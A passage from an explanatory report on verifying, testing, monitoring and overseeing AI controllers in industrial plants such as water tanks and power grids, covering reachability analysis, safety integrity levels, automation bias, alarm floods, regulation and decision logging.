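Reachability analysis can also prove that no breach exists within stated assumptions. It works with ranges of values instead of single ones. Suppose the tank's true level is between 8.9 and 9.5 metres, the limit is 9.5, and the sensor may be correct or read up to 4.2 metres too low. The controller uses the earlier pump formula, 50 + 10 × (5.0 − reading), and updates the speed once a minute. The calculation for one minute is:

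1. The reading is between 8.9 − 4.2 = 4.7 metres and 9.5 metres.
2. The pump speed is therefore between 5% and 53%.
3. At those speeds, the level changes by between −9 and +0.6 centimetres.
4. The new level is between 8.81 and 9.506 metres.

The upper figure is above the limit, but the breach isn't real, because the figure combines the highest level, 9.5 metres, with a reading of 4.7, which is possible only at a level of 8.9. Verification software deals with this by splitting the range. If it treats 8.9–9.1, 9.1–9.3 and 9.3–9.5 metres separately, the highest possible level is 9.498 metres, which proves that the tank stays within its limit. Splitting wouldn't help if the sensor could read five metres too low, because the loop could then settle at a reading of 5.0 metres and a true level of 10.0, which would be a real breach.

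For a neural network, the software carries the ranges through every layer. Each layer can add some overestimation, so large networks need tighter bounds or more splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines the two. The table gives the sizes of some of the competition's networks, which the verification programs had to attempt but did not necessarily solve.

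| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Generator settings and power flows on a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |

In the grid problem, a neural network predicts how to run the generators. The software has to show that when loads vary within a set range, the predictions never violate the limits on lines, generators and voltages by more than a set tolerance. The aircraft problem is closer to a sensor fault, because some of its tests change between two and 16 inputs by 5% to 40% and check how much the estimate changes.

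Most of these problems concern a single calculation by the network. A controller's action changes its next input, so a proof about a control loop has to follow the ranges through many steps. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes CORA, a program that can handle both kinds of problem. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses controllers that don't know the exact state of the process, as is usual when sensors are imperfect. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the table, so for an AI operator built on one, it is more practical to verify the small safety filter or fallback controller around it.

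Verification software can be wrong too. In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Part of the difficulty is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A proof that leaves a margin of a millionth of a metre may therefore not hold for the program that runs the pump.

### What a clean test record shows

When a proof is out of reach, engineers have to rely on counting failures. If a controller fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence:

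(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. The next table compares this with the safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed.

| Level | Failure probability must be below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 |

So 3,000 trials without a failure only just reach the least demanding end of SIL 3. They aren't enough for the rating, which also depends on the sensor, the valve and how engineers developed the software. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% takes about 4,740 trials in total with no further failures.

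The requirements are much harder to meet for a system that acts continuously. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and showing this directly takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The National Academies cite a required failure rate of less than one in a billion for some critical subsystems. They contrast this with the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone.

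The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Simulator tests often meet neither condition. Suppose 3,000 runs consist of 30 fault patterns, each with 100 random noise variations. If the noise hardly affects the result, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Even if all 3,000 trials were independent, spreading them evenly over the eight cells of the tank's test table would give 375 per cell, so the bound for any one cell would be 0.8%.

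Faults that the simulator leaves out can matter even more. Suppose it covers 95% of the false readings that occur in a real plant, and the controller fails on half of the rest. The controller's real failure rate on false readings is then at least 2.5%, or 25 times the bound, and more simulated trials won't reveal this. A good result may not hold outside the conditions tested. In an example from the National Academies, racing drones trained with reinforcement learning beat a human champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat them after a small change to the track.

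### Monitoring and retesting

Tests and proofs hold only under certain conditions, so software should check those conditions while the AI operator is running. A runtime monitor can check that readings are recent, that answers arrive on time, and that the sensor differs from independent instruments by no more than the safety filter allows for. If a check fails, the monitor switches control to the fallback controller.

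Checking whether a situation resembles the ones in the tests is harder. The National Academies note that it is difficult to determine with existing methods whether training data cover a new input. Checking each sensor separately isn't enough, because ordinary values can form an unusual combination. At Taum Sauk, for example, the level reading stayed flat while two pumps were running.

A sensitive monitor also produces false alarms. If it checks once a minute and is wrong 0.1% of the time, it will raise about 526 false alarms a year. Requiring three failed checks in a row almost eliminates them if the errors are independent, but it delays a true alarm by two minutes, which could be most of the time available in the tank.

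Any change to the model calls for new tests, because a retrained network may fail even if the previous version passed 3,000 trials without an error. This is hard for a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained every day, because three weeks of hardware tests can't fit between daily updates. Engineers can run fast simulated tests on every version, save the slower tests for less frequent releases, and keep the last approved version ready in case the new one fails. If a supplier hosts the model, the plant also needs a guarantee that the supplier won't change it without notice.

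If engineers adjust the model after every failure until it passes, it may fit those tests without improving elsewhere. They therefore need to set aside test cases that they never use for adjustments. They also need to retest the model when the plant changes, for example after staff move a sensor or replace a pump.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

General safety standards are only beginning to cover learned systems. The National Academies report that many current standards don't directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. The published edition of IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels, dates from 2010. Voting on key parts of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

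The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's summary of Part 1 (IEC, 2026). The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* divides AI software into classes. Broadly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. The draft covers class I, but covers class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. In its summary of Part 3, on software, IEC (2026) also lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

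ISO/IEC TS 22440 is still in development. Part 1 will contain requirements, and Part 3 will give examples. Part 3 was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. For now, engineers can consult ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but doesn't set requirements.

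DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part of the specification, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects equipment run by AI. The second arrangement can need much less testing. To show directly that an AI operator makes the tank overflow no more than once in 200 years, engineers would need 600 years of operation without an overflow. With an independent float switch that fails one time in 200, they only have to show that the AI operator triggers the switch no more than once a year. Three years without a trigger is enough at 95% confidence, as long as the model and the plant stay the same.

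## Human operators and the rules on who decides

An independent float switch protects the tank at its limit, but someone or something must still decide what to do when the forecast and the reading disagree below that limit. Most official guidance assigns this decision to a person. People can judge the conflict well when they have time to gather evidence that the AI operator lacks.

### What a person can add

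In the tank, where the forecast is 5.0 metres and the reading is 9.2, the person at the control desk can stop the pump and phone a colleague to check the level with a dipstick. If this takes ten minutes, the level falls by one metre, which is harmless whichever figure is right. The check settles the question because the dipstick shares no wiring, calibration or software with the sensor. In the 2003 blackout, an engineer failed to work out a problem from the data, and a phone call to a neighbouring coordinator then settled it in minutes.

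In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise owners to train staff to compare an AI system's output with alternative sensors, including human senses. A technician can hear whether a pump is running or feel whether a pipe is warm without relying on the plant's data network.

Staff also know about work in progress. If a level reading jumped while a technician was recalibrating the sensor, the recalibration is the likely cause. This advantage may not last, because software can also read maintenance records if the plant keeps them digitally. A person's ability to go and look at the equipment is harder to replace. But a human operator who only compares the AI operator's advice with a screen fed by the same sensor adds no new evidence.

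### Too little time and too many alarms

Whether anyone can make such a check depends on how fast the process moves.

| Situation | Time available | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Six disconnections in Spain, April 2025 | 0.65 seconds | Relays |
| Sudden loss of a large power plant | A few seconds | Governors, then automatic generation control |
| Tank at 9.2 metres with the pump at full speed | 3 minutes to the limit | An automatic stop, then a person |
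| Texas City tower, from 10:31 a.m. | Nearly 3 hours | A person |
| PJM's forecast error on the evening of 23 December 2022 | About 13 hours | A person |

Three minutes would be enough for a phone call if the operator noticed the problem at once. That is unlikely in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took five seconds to read, the two of them could not have read them all, even if they had done nothing else.

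AI can shorten an operator's alarm list by grouping related alarms, but it can also add false ones. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real problem occurs.

A teaching example shows why that comparison matters. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, Dziho (2026) trained a small model to flag points on a test network where the voltage was at risk. It flagged 16 of the 21 risky points and 2 of the 24 normal ones, so 16 of its 18 warnings were right. But nearly half of the 45 points were risky. If only 1% were, about 11 of every 12 warnings would be false at the same error rates. An operator would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and the model would still miss about a quarter of the risky points.

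### Lost practice

People get less practice at an AI operator's job as the AI gets better at it. Suppose a plant has ten serious conflicts a year between forecast and reading, and the AI operator resolves nine of them. With five shift teams, each team handles a conflict about once in five years. CISA lists the resulting loss of manual skill as a risk of relying heavily on AI. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, says that people who oversee fewer decisions may understand less about how those decisions affect the grid.

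Simulator exercises can replace some of the lost practice. They work best if they include false readings as well as true alarms, since staff who train only on true alarms learn to act on every alarm.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, without checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both forms in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

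The students could see accurate gauges throughout, so they had the evidence they needed. They were not trained control-room staff, so the exact rates may not carry over to a plant. Experienced operators know their equipment better, but they may also have seen the same system give good advice for years.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In an opinion piece in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026), Sean Burri, an engineer at the utility Dominion Energy, argues that if engineers can't see why a model predicts a repair will take 45 minutes instead of 60, they may ignore the prediction.

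Because of these two mistakes, having a human check every decision can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI operator makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the wrong decisions (90) but also overrides 2% of the right ones (198).

| Review | Wrong decisions that stand | Right decisions overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
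| Every decision | 10 | 198 | 208 |
| Only 200 decisions where forecast and reading conflict | 46 | 3 | 49 |

The last row assumes that 60 of the 100 wrong decisions are among those 200. Reviewing everything is still worthwhile if a wrong decision by the AI operator is more than 2.2 times as bad as a needless override. If the reviewer catches only 35% of the wrong decisions, as the students did with false instructions, a wrong decision has to be more than 5.7 times as bad. Reviewing only the conflicts gives the fewest errors, but it misses the cases where the forecast and the reading agree and are both wrong. Reviewing a small random sample of the other decisions could reveal some of these.

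### When a person and a controller both act

The controller may still override a person who has decided correctly. Suppose the tank is half full, and a human operator who knows this sets the pump to 50%. If the level loop is still using the false reading of 9.2 metres, it resets the pump to 8% a second later, and will do so again each time the operator raises the speed.

Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, studied such conflicts in simulated process equipment, including a vessel that separates oil from gas. Sensor faults, cyberattacks and human errors can all cause them. Wen concludes that a conflict is a hazard separate from the fault that caused it, and can quickly increase risk. The simulations show how a conflict could develop, but they don't measure how often conflicts happen in working plants.

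One remedy is to let only the person or the controller command the pump at any time, and to show clearly which one is in control. When the person takes over, the controller should stop sending commands. When the person hands control back, the controller should start from the pump's current speed so that the speed doesn't jump.

### Official guidance

The nine agencies' firmest warning about using AI is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial control. Their main reason is that a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. Better models may do this less often, but fewer false answers would not make them fast enough for many safety decisions or small enough to verify.

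CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control by other AI systems without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. Because problems can escalate before staff notice them, they suggest bringing a person in in predefined situations, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or an alternative sensor gives a conflicting reading. They also want owners to decide in advance how poor an AI system's output must be before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

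In a 2024 paper on AI in grid operations, NERC also gives the human operator the final say. Texas RE, which works under NERC, has kept to that position. In the March 2026 slides, Dziho calls AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and recommends human review of its advice. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk to the region's grid.

### Binding duties

All of that advice is voluntary, but NERC's reliability standards are mandatory. They require grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. Those operators don't have to approve every action, and relays and automatic generation control act without them. The staffing requirement therefore doesn't determine how much an AI operator may do without human approval.

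The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. An AI system that decides when to trip a pump would probably qualify. A load forecaster is harder to classify, because a bad forecast can contribute to a blackout but people and software have several chances to correct it.

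Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias. Plant owners must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. An AI operator installed now may well still be running then, so its owner has good reason to include the logs and the stop control from the start.

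### What regulators know about utilities' AI

On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to list all their uses of AI and disclose their AI policies. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must also state what kind of model they use and report twice a year, with the first filings due in 60 days.

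The order only opened an inquiry, although Utility Dive's headline calls it an audit. Once the commission has the utilities' policies, it plans to compare them with common frameworks for AI governance. The regulators said at the outset that they did not know how widely utilities were using AI.

Utilities are known to use AI to predict outages and analyse drone images of trees near power lines. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also lists facility inspections and customer service. None of these uses directly controls a breaker or a power plant. The inventory could show whether any utility uses AI for such control, but it would not show what the AI did on a particular day.

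The expert quoted by Wilden doubted that most utilities could reconstruct an AI system's actions, and a survey by the security company Netwrix gives that view some indirect support. Utility Dive reports that about three-quarters of the 1,889 organisations surveyed were not fully overseeing what their AI accounts did, although 41% let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. The survey covered 60 industries, and Netwrix sells products for managing such accounts.

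Some utilities have promised to keep people responsible without explaining what they will automate. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to have AI agents carry out multistep processes while people remain accountable, but it declined to say which processes.

### What a decision log needs

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity unique to that system. Investigators would need somewhat more information to reconstruct a conflict between a forecast and a reading.

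| What to record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| The forecast, when the model made it, and the model's version | What the AI operator expected |
| Each reading, its time, and whether a sensor measured it or software filled it in | Whether the evidence was real and recent |
| The residual and any test that rejected the reading | Whether the AI operator noticed the conflict |
| The proposed action and the command that reached the equipment | Whether a safety filter or a person changed it |
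| What the screen showed and what the person did | Whether the person could have known better |

Such a log need not be large. BCOOLER, the learned controller for chiller plants, took in 50 measurements every five minutes, or 14,400 values a day, and a laptop could hold decades of that data.

Replaying the log might not reproduce the decision, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. The log therefore has to contain the original output. It should also separate the model's explanation from the data it received, since a model can generate a sensible explanation that had little to do with its choice. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

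### Dividing authority between people and machines

A person with hours to spare can find evidence that no sensor supplies, and a relay can act within a fraction of a second. A rule that always gives the decision to one of them will fail in some of the situations above. A more practical rule bases the choice on the time available and the harm a mistake would do.

Every request for a person's approval needs a default action in case nobody answers in time. For the tank, software could request approval to stop the pump, wait one minute, and stop it if there is no reply. For a pump that feeds a boiler, the default might be to keep running while a second instrument checks the reading. In both cases, people choose the default beforehand, when they can compare the consequences calmly. Requests also have to be rare. Someone who had to approve a controller's settings every five minutes would face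 96 requests in an eight-hour shift, and would probably soon approve them without looking.

People can also exercise authority by agreeing on limits in advance and letting software act within them. Emerald AI's software, which adjusts data centres' power use at a utility's request, works this way. According to Utility Dive, the utility and the data centre first agree on how large the cuts may be, how long they may last and how much notice the data centre gets. The data centre also sets a minimum supply for its critical work. In a British test, the software cut a data centre's AI load by more than a third in under a minute, too fast for people to negotiate each cut.

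Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing to trial the software, still insists on full control of the breaker that feeds a data centre if the owner wants a faster connection. This gives the utility's staff the final say even if the software fails. But EPRI warns that suddenly disconnecting a very large data centre could damage its equipment and disturb the grid. The utility therefore needs separate rules on when staff may open the breaker.

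The person with the final say should not be able to bypass a protective limit on the spot. At Taum Sauk, staff with full authority over the plant weakened the backup probes, and they had a good reason. A person who doubts a limit can ask for a review by engineers who have the calculations and don't need to make an immediate decision about a pump. The limit stays in force for both the person and the AI operator until the engineers finish.
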